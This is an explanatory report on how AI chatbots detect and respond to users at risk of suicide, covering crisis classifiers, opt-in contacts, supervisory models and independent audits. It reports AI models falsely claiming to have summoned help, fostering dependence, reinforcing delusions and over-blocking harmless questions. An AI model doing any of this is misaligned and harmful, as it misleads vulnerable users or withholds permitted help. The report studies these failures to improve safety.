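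Parents get the alerts only if they know that their child uses ChatGPT and think the matter serious enough to link the accounts. Many won't know, since most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody. Parents who link accounts are also likely to be more watchful, and might have noticed their child's distress anyway.

The link covers only the account the parent knows about. A teenager can open a second account or use another company's chatbot. An alert from ChatGPT could not have helped Emma, the girl in the lawsuit against Google, because she was allegedly using Gemini.

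### Who signs up

The people who choose opt-in protections may differ from those who most need them. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. Someone who believes this has a strong reason not to ask a friend to be on call. Lockman expects people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts to be especially reluctant.

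Some people at high risk do want opt-in contacts, though. Earlier in 2026, Whiteside and her colleagues held focus groups with people who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts. Participants wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly, for times when the thoughts became overwhelming.

But they came from peer support groups, so they had already talked to others about suicide and knew that talking could help. Lockman is describing people who have not yet had that experience. The same difference probably affects who writes a digital advance statement.

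The total number of sign-ups would not show whether the feature reaches people at risk. Suppose a chatbot has a million adult users, 50,000 of them (5%) name a contact, and 10,000 will have a suicidal crisis this year. If people at risk sign up at the same rate as everyone else, 500 of the 10,000 will have a contact when the crisis comes. If feeling like a burden lowers their rate to 1%, only 100 will. If past crises make them more willing to sign up and their rate is 20%, 2,000 will. The company could report the same 50,000 sign-ups in all three cases.

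A better measure would be the share of seriously worrying conversations that come from accounts with an opt-in contact. Even in the most optimistic of these cases, 8,000 of the 10,000 people would have no contact for ChatGPT to notify.

Offering the trusted-contact feature to every new user would lead more people to name a contact, and would make doing so seem as ordinary as it does at a doctor's surgery. The hardest part would remain for someone who has confided only in a chatbot, because the invitation explains what a trusted contact is for, and sending it may be the first hint they have ever given a friend that they might need help. Lockman doubts that a chatbot can help people overcome such barriers or replace a trained professional who helps them work out whom to choose. A therapist could go through the settings with a patient, but that helps only people who already have a therapist.

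## Can guardrails recognise risk and act on it in time?

ChatGPT can alert a trusted contact only if its systems first detect that the user may be in danger, and crisis banners depend on the same kind of detection. Guardrails need no preparation by the user, so they can cover people who would never name a contact. But they offer no protection when they miss the danger, and users learn to ignore them if they react to everything.

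### From a message to a banner

Most guardrails for suicide and self-harm rely on a classifier. They typically work like this:

1. The classifier processes the user's latest message, the chatbot's draft reply or a longer stretch of the conversation.
2. It produces a score, for instance between 0 and 1, for how strongly the text resembles the examples of danger in its training.
3. The software compares this score with a threshold that the company has chosen. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.62 triggers a response and a score of 0.48 does not.
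4. Above the threshold, the software may show a banner, block the reply, pass the conversation to a more careful model or send it to a human reviewer.

In December 2025, Anthropic described the classifier it uses on Claude.ai as a small AI model that scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's formal protocol also covers people who want advice on helping someone else. When the classifier detects any of these, a banner offers a helpline, a chat with a trained person or other local services.

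The banner is triggered by a classifier rather than by Claude, so it can appear beside a poor reply. Claude can also refer someone to a crisis line when the classifier has missed the danger. Anthropic says in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* that it would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. According to the same page, the banner will not reappear for about two hours after a user has seen it.

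That pause keeps people from seeing the banner constantly, but it makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose that at 11 p.m. a student asks about a suicide in a novel and dismisses the banner. If she writes at midnight that she wants to die, the banner can't return until about 1 a.m., so she will have to rely on Claude's reply.

Anthropic gave test scores for Claude's replies in its December post, but none for the classifier. In the protocol, the company says only that it regularly evaluates its detection systems. Outside testers for Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude showed crisis resources, including a way to call or text 988 directly, when they signalled a crisis. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the system misses people who signal a crisis less clearly or flags people who are safe.

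In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with this by changing Claude's standing instructions on Claude.ai. Those instructions and the banner are part of Anthropic's own app, so a firm that builds a different chatbot on Claude would need to supply its own.

### Why a good classifier flags so many people who are safe

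Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a classifier works. Sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people not in danger whom it does not flag. A false positive is a flag on someone who is not in danger.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 1,000 of them are in danger in a given week. That share, 0.1%, is slightly smaller than OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for signs of suicidal planning or intent. The table shows how a hypothetical classifier might perform at three thresholds.

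| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | In danger and flagged | In danger and missed | False positives | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 95% | 980 | 20 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Medium | 90% | 99% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| High | 70% | 99.9% | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41% |

Even at the medium threshold, 11 of every 12 flags are wrong, because safe people far outnumber those in danger, as in the imagined test for suicide. Lowering the threshold finds 80 more people in danger but adds almost 40,000 false positives. Raising it removes about 9,000 false positives but misses 200 more people in danger.

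The right threshold depends on what a flag triggers. A dismissible banner costs little, so a company can reasonably show it to 50,000 people to reach 980. Human review is much more expensive. If each case takes five minutes and reviewers work 40 hours a week, the low threshold would require about 106 reviewers per million users, and the high one three or four. A chatbot with a billion users would need more than 100,000 reviewers at the low threshold and about 3,500 at the high one.

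Blocking a reply can also do more harm than showing a banner, because a distressed person may experience it as an abrupt end to the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar trade-off in cybersecurity, where the company's classifiers block some harmless requests to leave a wider safety margin. A programmer whose request is blocked loses some time, but someone who has just confided in a chatbot may decide not to confide again. A company could avoid much of this trade-off by using a low threshold for banners and a higher one for blocking and human review.

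False positives also build up over a conversation. If a classifier checks each message separately and has a specificity of 99%, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. This assumes that the errors are independent, but in practice they probably cluster among people whose jokes, slang or choice of subject the classifier repeatedly misclassifies.

The definition of an error depends on what the company wants to find. Anthropic deliberately flags fiction about suicide, so it counts a banner shown to a novelist as a success, even if the novelist is well. A classifier could therefore score very highly at finding conversations about suicide and still be poor at finding people in danger.

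### How well people and models agree

Accuracy scores also depend on someone deciding which messages show a crisis, and experts often disagree. For *Between Help and Harm*, four people with expertise in mental health or experience of mental illness labelled each of 206 messages as either no crisis or one of six kinds of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking). Depending on the pair, two people chose the same label for 58% to 72% of the messages.

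On this task, GPT-4o mini, the best of three language models, agreed with the experts 74% of the time on average, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. That is a good result for a small model from 2024, but the disagreement among experts also makes their labels an unreliable standard for measuring any classifier.

The experts disagreed mostly about where ordinary distress becomes a crisis. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another labelled it no crisis about half the time. They disagreed in a similar way about risk-taking, but rarely confused the other categories. Suicidal thoughts are therefore easier to recognise than many other kinds of crisis, at least when people state them.

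The researchers then used GPT-4o mini to label another 2,046 messages and had five models answer them. Across all the messages, between 0.26% and 2.79% of replies were harmful. For self-harm, the rate was at most 1.2% for GPT-5 nano but 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies, including its own, and agreed with two human raters somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

All five models did worse when a message only implied danger. They sometimes simply answered factual questions that would be worrying from someone in crisis, even though they could label the same kind of message as a sign of crisis. This is a strong practical argument for a separate guardrail, because a model that only has to look for danger may notice what the same model misses while trying to be helpful.

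### A banner that appeared for the wrong cases

A guardrail in a real product can be much less reliable than a test of labels suggests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how the feature responded to invented patients, starting two days after the launch.

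Seven of the scenarios involved suicidal thoughts. The researchers wrote each in two versions, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood test results. They ran each of the 14 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, any misleading comments about how serious the problem was, and any obstacles to getting care.

ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes, and in none of the 160 replies to the other ten. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had been having suicidal thoughts for weeks and had a method in mind. The banner appeared all 16 times when the researchers gave only his history, but never when they added normal blood test results, even though such results do not make a suicidal person safer.

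The banner was also less reliable for patients who seemed to be at greater risk. It appeared more consistently for someone who had not considered a method of suicide than for people who had, although considering a method is a more severe level on the Columbia scale than having general thoughts of suicide. Three scenarios described active suicidal thoughts with a method in mind, and the banner appeared in only one of their six versions.

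Ramaswamy and colleagues could see whether the banner appeared but not why. The blood results may have made the message look more like a routine medical question. If so, the classifier was responding to the kind of message rather than to what the patient had disclosed. Users can't easily allow for this because they can't know which details will suppress the banner.

ChatGPT Health sometimes gave advice even when the banner was missing. In every run of the 27-year-old's case, it told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians on the research team considered acceptable. The test also covered only a few scenarios over three days, and required the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. OpenAI has since announced changes to how ChatGPT recognises risk, so the current failure rate may be quite different. But the test shows that a company can release a health product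 to the public with a banner that fails to appear when a user plainly states suicidal thoughts.

### Risk that builds up slowly

Neither of these studies tested a conversation that became more worrying over time. A man might tell a chatbot over three hours that he has stopped sleeping, that his family would manage better without him, and that he has found a new home for his dog. If the three messages score 0.3, 0.45 and 0.35 against a threshold of 0.5, a classifier that checks each message separately will not flag any of them, although a friend who heard all three would be alarmed.

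A company could instead have the classifier process the whole conversation or keep a running risk score. Either could flag the man in this example. But somebody who complains about a terrible job for three hours will also accumulate worrying remarks, so the company would have to accept more false positives or raise the threshold.

A chatbot's own caution can weaken as a conversation grows longer. A separate guardrail that checks only the latest message avoids this problem because it ignores earlier messages, but for the same reason it misses danger that is spread across many messages. It would make sense to check both each message and the conversation as a whole. Companies would need to test this combination on long conversations, since good results on single messages are little evidence that it works on long ones.

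### Checking the reply with written rules

An ordinary classifier gives a score without a reason, so its developers may struggle to find out why it missed somebody. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to make each decision traceable. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled four rules for a chatbot's replies:

- If the user is in crisis or is talking about self-harm, the reply must contain a recognised crisis number.
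- If the user's distress or difficulty in functioning is at least moderate, the reply must suggest a licensed professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for a medicine it names.
- In a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not approve of the behaviour or give a numerical target.

A language model answers 15 factual questions about the user's message and the reply, such as how distressed the user seems and whether the reply suggests a professional. An exact text search supplies the sixteenth fact, whether the reply contains 988 or 911. Ordinary software then applies rules to these facts and, depending on which rule the reply breaks, blocks the reply or adds a line suggesting professional help. The same 16 facts always produce the same decision, and a developer can see which ones led to it.

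The researchers compared this system with a language model that received the same rules and judged each reply directly. Of 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911, the direct judge wrongly flagged 55 as needing a crisis number, a mistake the text search can't make. When the researchers asked the same model only whether those 55 replies contained a recognised crisis resource, it answered correctly for 54.

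The rule-based system did worse on a more important measure. Clinicians labelled 81 cases as not breaking the crisis-number rule. The rule-based system wrongly flagged 39 of them, while the direct judge wrongly flagged 23. Each missed two of the 13 cases that did break the rule. Although its rules were clear, the rule-based system still depended on a language model to supply the facts.

Revising the rules and questions led to 25 fewer false alarms but two more missed crisis signals, the same trade-off that comes from moving a threshold. Before the revision, the system detected a crisis signal in 17 of the 18 messages where the clinicians thought the crisis-number rule was relevant (a sensitivity of 94.4%), and correctly found none in 21 of the other 76 (a specificity of 27.6%). After the revision, it was right about 15 of the 18 and 46 of the 76.

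The revision also unexpectedly raised the share of replies the system blocked, from 6% to 16%, on 500 borderline health questions that most AI safety filters in a panel had judged harmless. Because the system kept a record of its facts, Lyu and colleagues could trace most of the rise to a reworded question about acute distress. The language model often failed to answer this question, and the system treated each missing answer as a sign of danger.

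That policy also led the system to add a suggestion of professional help to another 73% of the replies, and left only 11% unchanged. If it had ignored missing answers, it would have blocked fewer than 5% of the replies. The clinicians saw these drawbacks and still preferred caution. Their choice is understandable because a missed crisis could be fatal, but users who see a referral after almost every health question will probably stop noticing it.

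Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for the public. It judges a single message and reply, so it has not been tested on risk that emerges gradually. It also accepts only American emergency numbers, so a reply to a British user would fail the first rule even if it gave the number for Samaritans. The system's best feature is that developers and clinicians can find and debate such faults, which is much harder with an unexplained score.

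### A second model that looks for dependence

Most guardrails look for suicide, self-harm and other obvious dangers. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIELD, a system built to catch unhealthy relationships earlier. A second language model supervises the chatbot and looks for five problems: encouraging excessive attachment, crossing personal boundaries, taking part in abusive role play, manipulating users into staying, and discouraging human relationships. When it finds one, it adds a warning.

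The researchers wrote 100 test prompts with the help of language models and gave them to five chatbots. One researcher with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of the 498 usable replies (12.9%) concerning. SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64 and missed the other 26 (5.2% of all replies). It also flagged 22 acceptable replies. Its sensitivity was therefore 59% and its specificity 95%, and more than a third of its flags were wrong.

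Ben-Zion and colleagues describe the fall from 12.9% to 5.2% as a reduction in concerning content, but it reflects how many concerning replies SHIELD flagged. Users would still see those replies alongside the warnings, so the fall doesn't show whether the replies affected them less. General warnings about sycophancy did not reliably weaken a chatbot's influence. SHIELD's warnings are more specific because they respond to a particular reply, but the test involved no real users, so it could not show whether people would heed them.

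Changing the supervisor's instructions worked much like changing a threshold. With the most detailed instructions, it caught 59% of the concerning replies. With the briefest, it caught 30% but flagged fewer acceptable ones. The choice of supervising model mattered even more. Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety filter, caught none of the concerning replies, so a company can't assume that a filter built for other dangers will detect emotional manipulation.

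Many of the prompts were designed to provoke bad replies, which made SHIELD's flags look more accurate than they would be in ordinary use. If only 1% of replies were concerning and SHIELD's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about one flag in ten would be correct. SHIELD is a promising way to look for problems that suicide filters ignore, but it has not yet been tested on the kind of relationship it was built to detect. Each test was a single exchange, and dependence develops over weeks or months.

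Both systems also take time, about 14 seconds per reply for the rule-based check and about four for the direct judge on the researchers' equipment. A chatbot usually displays its reply as it generates it, so a company must either make users wait for the check or risk withdrawing words they have already read. Ben-Zion and colleagues warn that people may switch off a safety system that noticeably slows the conversation. A company could run the slower check only on conversations that a fast classifier has flagged, but this would not help people the classifier missed.

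### False claims that help is coming

A reply can sound caring and include sensible advice but still mislead the user about what the chatbot has done. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, studied replies in which models claimed they had taken, or could take, protective action that was impossible for them, such as calling the police or sending paramedics.

The study tested eight models in 13,600 sessions. In most scenarios, the instructions described the model as an assistant at a place such as a water park, bar or library, but gave it no way to contact anyone and did not spell out its limits. The model then had to respond to an injury or dispute. In some versions one person described what had happened, and in others the people involved argued in front of the model.

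False claims were very common in the arguments. In the bar scenario, they appeared in 61% of one model's sessions and in at least 98% of every other model's. They were less common when one person told the story, which is closer to how people normally use a chatbot. But when someone described being hurt in a dispute over a poolside seat, seven of the eight models still made false claims in at least 57% of sessions.

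The models behaved very differently when one person described violence by a partner. None made a false claim, and all eight gave a crisis hotline in at least 76% of sessions. Lee suggests that developers have taught models how to respond to partner violence but not to a fight at a water park. Without such training, a model that has learned to be helpful may make up the help it offers. This explanation is plausible, but Lee could not inspect the models' training to check it.

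If the explanation is right, false claims may be fairly rare in conversations about suicide, which developers have worked on heavily. The study did not include such a conversation, and it used only one wording for each scenario. It also defined false claims broadly, counting an offer to call staff even if the model asked permission first, because the model had no way to make the call.

Even a low rate would matter in a crisis. If a woman tells a chatbot that she isn't safe and it falsely replies that it has alerted a crisis team, she may wait for a call instead of ringing somebody herself. That reply is worse than no referral, because it misinforms her and gives her a reason not to seek help. No study has measured how often people react this way, and Lee did not test the effect on users.

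The claim is also becoming easier to believe because ChatGPT can now alert a trusted contact or a parent. A user who has heard about these alerts could easily assume every chatbot sends them.

Lee recommends that developers tell a model clearly what it can't do in a particular product, although the study did not test such instructions. A guardrail could add a second check by holding back any reply that contradicts the app's record of whether it has sent an alert. That requires recognising a claim and looking up a fact, which is much easier than judging whether somebody is in danger.

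## How much do changes to the model and product achieve?

A guardrail can only deal with a bad reply after the model has written it. Developers can try to stop the model from writing it, or change the product so that a bad conversation ends sooner and has less effect afterwards.

### The main fixes

A company can have clinicians write ideal answers and rate sample replies, then retrain its model on both. The method is otherwise the same one that can make chatbots sycophantic. By October 2025, more than 170 clinicians had contributed to this work at OpenAI.

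As an example of the errors it wanted to correct, OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might treat this as playful and ask curious questions, which could strengthen the belief. OpenAI wanted the model instead to explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and to recommend rest.

Safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, replace some refusals with partial answers. Older training taught a model to judge whether a request was acceptable, then answer or decline. With safe completions, the model learns to help as much as it safely can, which may mean leaving out detail. A student who asks why people harm themselves could get an explanation of the emotions involved, without information that would help anyone do it. This partly answers clinicians' objections to the hard stop, but the model still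 has to recognise when a harmless-looking request comes from someone in danger.

To reduce sycophancy, a developer can give users' approval less weight in training, reward replies that disagree when they should, and test for flattery before each release. The aim is a chatbot that sympathises with someone's loneliness without agreeing that nobody cares about them. Training on long conversations, where the danger is spread over many messages, can teach a model to take earlier remarks into account. OpenAI's May 2026 changes had a similar purpose.

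Other fixes change the product without changing the model. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per session after longer sessions produced bizarre replies. Limits on memory stop a user's bad week from affecting later conversations, but they can also erase a warning sign. Their effect on safety is largely unmeasured because most audits test one conversation at a time.

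Finally, a company can withdraw a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users within days because many people complained. It has since withdrawn GPT-4o from the app again. Withdrawing a model eliminates its faults from that app, but people attached to it lose something they relied on.

### What OpenAI's percentages measure

OpenAI said in August 2025 that GPT-5 had cut "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. That reduction is relative to GPT-4o's rate, which OpenAI did not give. If 20 of every 100 GPT-4o replies were non-ideal, for example, fewer than 15 of every 100 GPT-5 replies would be. "Non-ideal" could cover anything from a clumsy phrase to a dangerous suggestion.

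The company's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, which also contained its weekly estimates of users in distress, gave three more figures for suicide and self-harm:

- In real use, an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by an estimated 65%.
- Clinicians who graded replies in difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.
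- In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5.

Failures in the last of these fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, although it looks like the smallest gain. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so 9% is not ChatGPT's failure rate for all suicidal users. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures are replies that another clinician would have accepted.

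The number of people who still got a poor reply depends on how often GPT-4o gave one. The following example assumes that each of the 1.2 million people a week who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent received one critical reply, and that the 25% and 65% reductions both applied to those replies. If one in five of GPT-4o's replies were poor, there would be 240,000 poor replies a week, falling to 180,000 with GPT-5 and 63,000 after the October update. If only one in 50 were poor, the number after the October update would be 6,300. OpenAI set the standards and did most of the measuring, so outside tests are especially valuable.

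### Newer models are safer in an obvious crisis

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or approve a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and tried to provoke a failure within ten turns, each consisting of one message and one reply. Another Claude model scored each conversation from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

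Newer versions generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) score of the nine models, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the worst.

A Claude model therefore came first in a test that Claude models ran. The researchers repeated Sonnet's test with GPT-5 as both user and judge, and its score rose to 1.9, where lower is better. They argue that this rules out favouritism because 1.9 is still better than GPT-5's score of 3.02. But the Claude auditors gave GPT-5 that score, so the two results aren't directly comparable. All nine models are also more than a year old.

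Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tested more recent models. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that it used automated judges to detect. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more lifelike.

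The recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were more likely than older ones to help users connect with other people. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is the best independent evidence that developers can make large improvements. However, the risk still depends heavily on the developer, and it remains considerable for users of the worst new model.

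A third audit, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), found that most models scored close to the maximum on basic conduct. It tested 33 models in 125 configurations, which differed in their instructions and in how long the model reasoned before replying. Each configuration was tested in 200 conversations of up to 20 turns, covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse and cases with no risk. Overall scores ranged from 81 to 99 out of 100, and GPT-5.5 scored highest.

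### Where the newer models still fail

Many of the remaining failures begin with a practical request. Transluce found that recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. A few also helped with farewell notes. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model may now urge someone to seek support and supply the troubling material in the same reply. This is a partial improvement on older models, which more often supplied the material without expressing concern.

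Safe-completion training may contribute to this pattern because it rewards a model for finding some part of a request it can help with, though Transluce did not test that explanation. Refusing all fiction about suicide would prevent these failures, but it would also turn away novelists and people who write to cope.

Models also do better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. For *DistressBench* (2026), licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations and nearly 7,000 criteria for judging replies. Across 25 models, in 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one action the clinicians had asked for, such as naming a particular crisis service. Even the strongest model did so in 15.9%. These replies contained nothing harmful, so a test that looks only for dangerous content would pass them.

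Vowels and colleagues found a related weakness in how models ask questions. A chatbot can easily sound caring without finding out whether the user is in immediate danger. The average score was 99.8 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for exploring risk, for instance by asking how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22 to 93.

Letting a model reason for longer lowered its combined score for judging and exploring risk in 21 of 30 matched comparisons and raised it in the other nine. Instructions to behave therapeutically helped in 24 comparisons and hurt in 37. Developers therefore can't assume that a change that improves one model will improve another.

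Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that almost all the chatbots still struggled with less obvious signs of distress in a test by the company Mpathic, in which trained psychologists talked to them. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it has an interest in finding problems it could help to solve. However, Transluce's results on creative writing support the same conclusion.

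A company's newer models are not always better than its older ones. Anthropic's June 2026 models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors until the company changed the models' instructions. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, newer versions stopped offering referrals sooner when users declined them. Safety training may also lead a model to interrupt therapy exercises that are meant to be distressing.

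### Long conversations

In Weilnhammer and colleagues' audit, chatbots' behaviour became more concerning as conversations went on, and the increase was steepest with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis. Often no single reply was alarming, but the chatbot's support fed the user's particular problem, as when it repeatedly reassured someone whose anxiety made them keep seeking reassurance.

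In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked at when chatbots first overstepped. They tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 with 50 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a fixed plan, the chatbots overstepped in 87.3% of conversations, after 9.2 turns on average. When the patients adapted to each reply and exploited any weakness, the rate was almost the same (88%), but the chatbots overstepped after only 4.6 turns on average.

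These percentages are less alarming than they look, because about half of the breaches were overpromises, such as assuring someone that they would definitely be fine. That is bad practice with an anxious person, because certainty brings brief relief and makes the next doubt harder to bear, but it is far less serious than encouraging self-harm, which was much rarer. The 20-turn limit also gave a chatbot up to 20 chances to make one mistake.

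A model can also become less likely to invite users to say more as a conversation goes on. The study that Sentio summarised is *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, by Judd, Vaz and colleagues. In it, 43 US therapists and trainees played fictional clients and graded 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model. Only 14% of the replies invited the client to say more about the problem. When the client mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% on the seventh turn.

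In the same conversations, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk. But each message included a new risk factor, so the study cannot separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of a more worrying one. If the number of disclosures was the cause, people who disclosed the most risk factors would be the least likely to be told that they could go on.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether correcting one reply makes the rest of a conversation safer. They replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 for concern with a safer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference lasted for the five further turns they measured.

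That result supports intervening early, and the researchers suggest that a classifier could trigger such rewrites before the user sees the reply. But the average improvement over those turns was only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. A chatbot that has started to reinforce a delusion would probably need more than one correction.

### Companion apps

Most of these audits tested general-purpose models, but *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) focused mainly on companion apps. Researchers at Singapore's media regulator and the nonprofit FAR.AI tested the public versions of six products between May and July 2026. On Character.AI, they tried three characters: a best friend, a therapist and a bully. Six simulated users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, described either suicidal thoughts or an explicit plan. GPT-5.4 then checked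 960 conversations of 20 turns for nine kinds of harmful behaviour.

| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The character that presented itself as a therapist did worse than the one designed to be a bully. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still ranked among the companion apps. At the planning stage, harmful behaviour became more frequent in Replika, Grok, and Character.AI's friend and therapist, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini became safer. The companion apps listened without judgement fairly often but rarely referred anyone to crisis services.

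Gaps this wide are unlikely to come from the grading alone, but nobody appears to have checked GPT-5.4's grading against clinicians' judgements of the same conversations. Six experts reviewed only the definitions of harmful behaviour. The study also doesn't show whether training, product design or the characters' instructions caused the difference. Still, it is fairly clear that improvements in the leading assistants had not spread to the products people use specifically for companionship.

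### Why the audits disagree

Vowels and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 almost 99 out of 100, but Liao and colleagues found at least one instance of harmful behaviour in 48.3% of its conversations. Both results can be right, because small risks in each reply add up over a conversation. A chatbot that behaved harmfully in 3% of its replies, at random, would score very well on an average over many questions, but it would behave harmfully at least once in 46% of 20-turn conversations.

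The audits also differ in who played the user and who did the grading.

| Audit | Who played the user | Length | Who graded | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Claude, trying to provoke failures | Up to 10 turns | Claude | Concern, from 1 to 10 |
| Transluce | Simulated users, informed by real usage | About 20 messages on average | Automated judges | Whether each of 14 behaviours occurred |
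| Vowels and colleagues | GPT-4o | Up to 20 turns | GPT-4o | Clinical skills, out of 100 |
| Cheng and colleagues | GPT-5.2, pressing for a breach | Up to 20 turns | GPT-5.2 | First overstepping reply |
| Liao and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 20 turns | GPT-5.4 | Instances of harmful behaviour |
| Judd and colleagues | Therapists and trainees | 7 turns | The same people | Five elements of a good reply |

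A simulated user who looks for weaknesses will find more failures than one who describes a bad week. The University of Oxford, where some of Weilnhammer's co-authors work, warns against using that audit to estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use. The same caution applies to Cheng and colleagues' 88% figure.

It is also hard to know whether simulated users behave like people in crisis. Vowels and colleagues compared the language of their simulated users with that of real conversations and found substantial overlap. But those conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison provides little evidence about how a suicidal person writes.

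A language model is a reasonable judge of chatbot replies, provided that somebody checks its ratings. Vowels and colleagues' judge matched the clinicians' agreed answer 94.2% of the time, while pairs of clinicians matched each other 89.4% of the time. The higher figure doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician, because one clinician's opinion varies more than an agreed answer. In Weilnhammer and colleagues' study, the judge's ratings correlated moderately with a human rater's (0.49), and the correlation between two human raters was 0.41. Some of the disagreement about chatbots arises because clinicians disagree about what a good reply is.

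Weilnhammer and Vowels both tested the models through the developer interface, without the banners, filters and memory of the consumer apps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave Transluce special access to compare the two, and it found that, apart from the banners, the apps were not generally safer. This makes it harder to dismiss the other audits for not testing the apps, at least for recent models. Transluce couldn't compare older models such as GPT-4o because their makers had already removed them from the apps.

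### The users whom a fix does not reach

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT but continued to supply it to software developers, so Transluce could still test it in 2026. Someone using an app built on GPT-4o may not know which model is replying, or that OpenAI no longer offers it in ChatGPT.

Open-weight models are even harder to fix. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone can download a copy and run it. If the developer later releases a safer version, the old copies don't change, and people can retrain them to be less cautious. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update of April 2025 within days because it ran the model on its own computers, but the developer of an open-weight model can't undo a release that other people have already downloaded.

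Third-party apps don't benefit when a company makes a fix in its own app rather than in the model, as Anthropic mostly did with its June 2026 models. The firms behind those apps can write their own instructions, which can make a large difference for weak models. In tests by Vowels and colleagues, therapeutic instructions raised the risk score of IBM's small Granite model by almost 18 points but lowered the score of one Nvidia model by six, so an app maker needs to test the exact combination of model and instructions it plans to release.

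Language may also limit who benefits. Cheng and colleagues found significantly more breaches in Chinese than in English. Vowels and colleagues tested only English, as did *DistressBench*, so their encouraging scores may not hold in other languages.

### Whether better replies prevent deaths

Nobody has yet shown that better replies lead to fewer suicides, attempts or injuries. The audits measure what chatbots write to simulated users, and Vowels and colleagues say they did not measure whether anyone sought help or felt better. OpenAI's figures come from real use, but they also describe only replies. A chatbot that stops encouraging suicide will probably do less harm, but nobody knows how much less.

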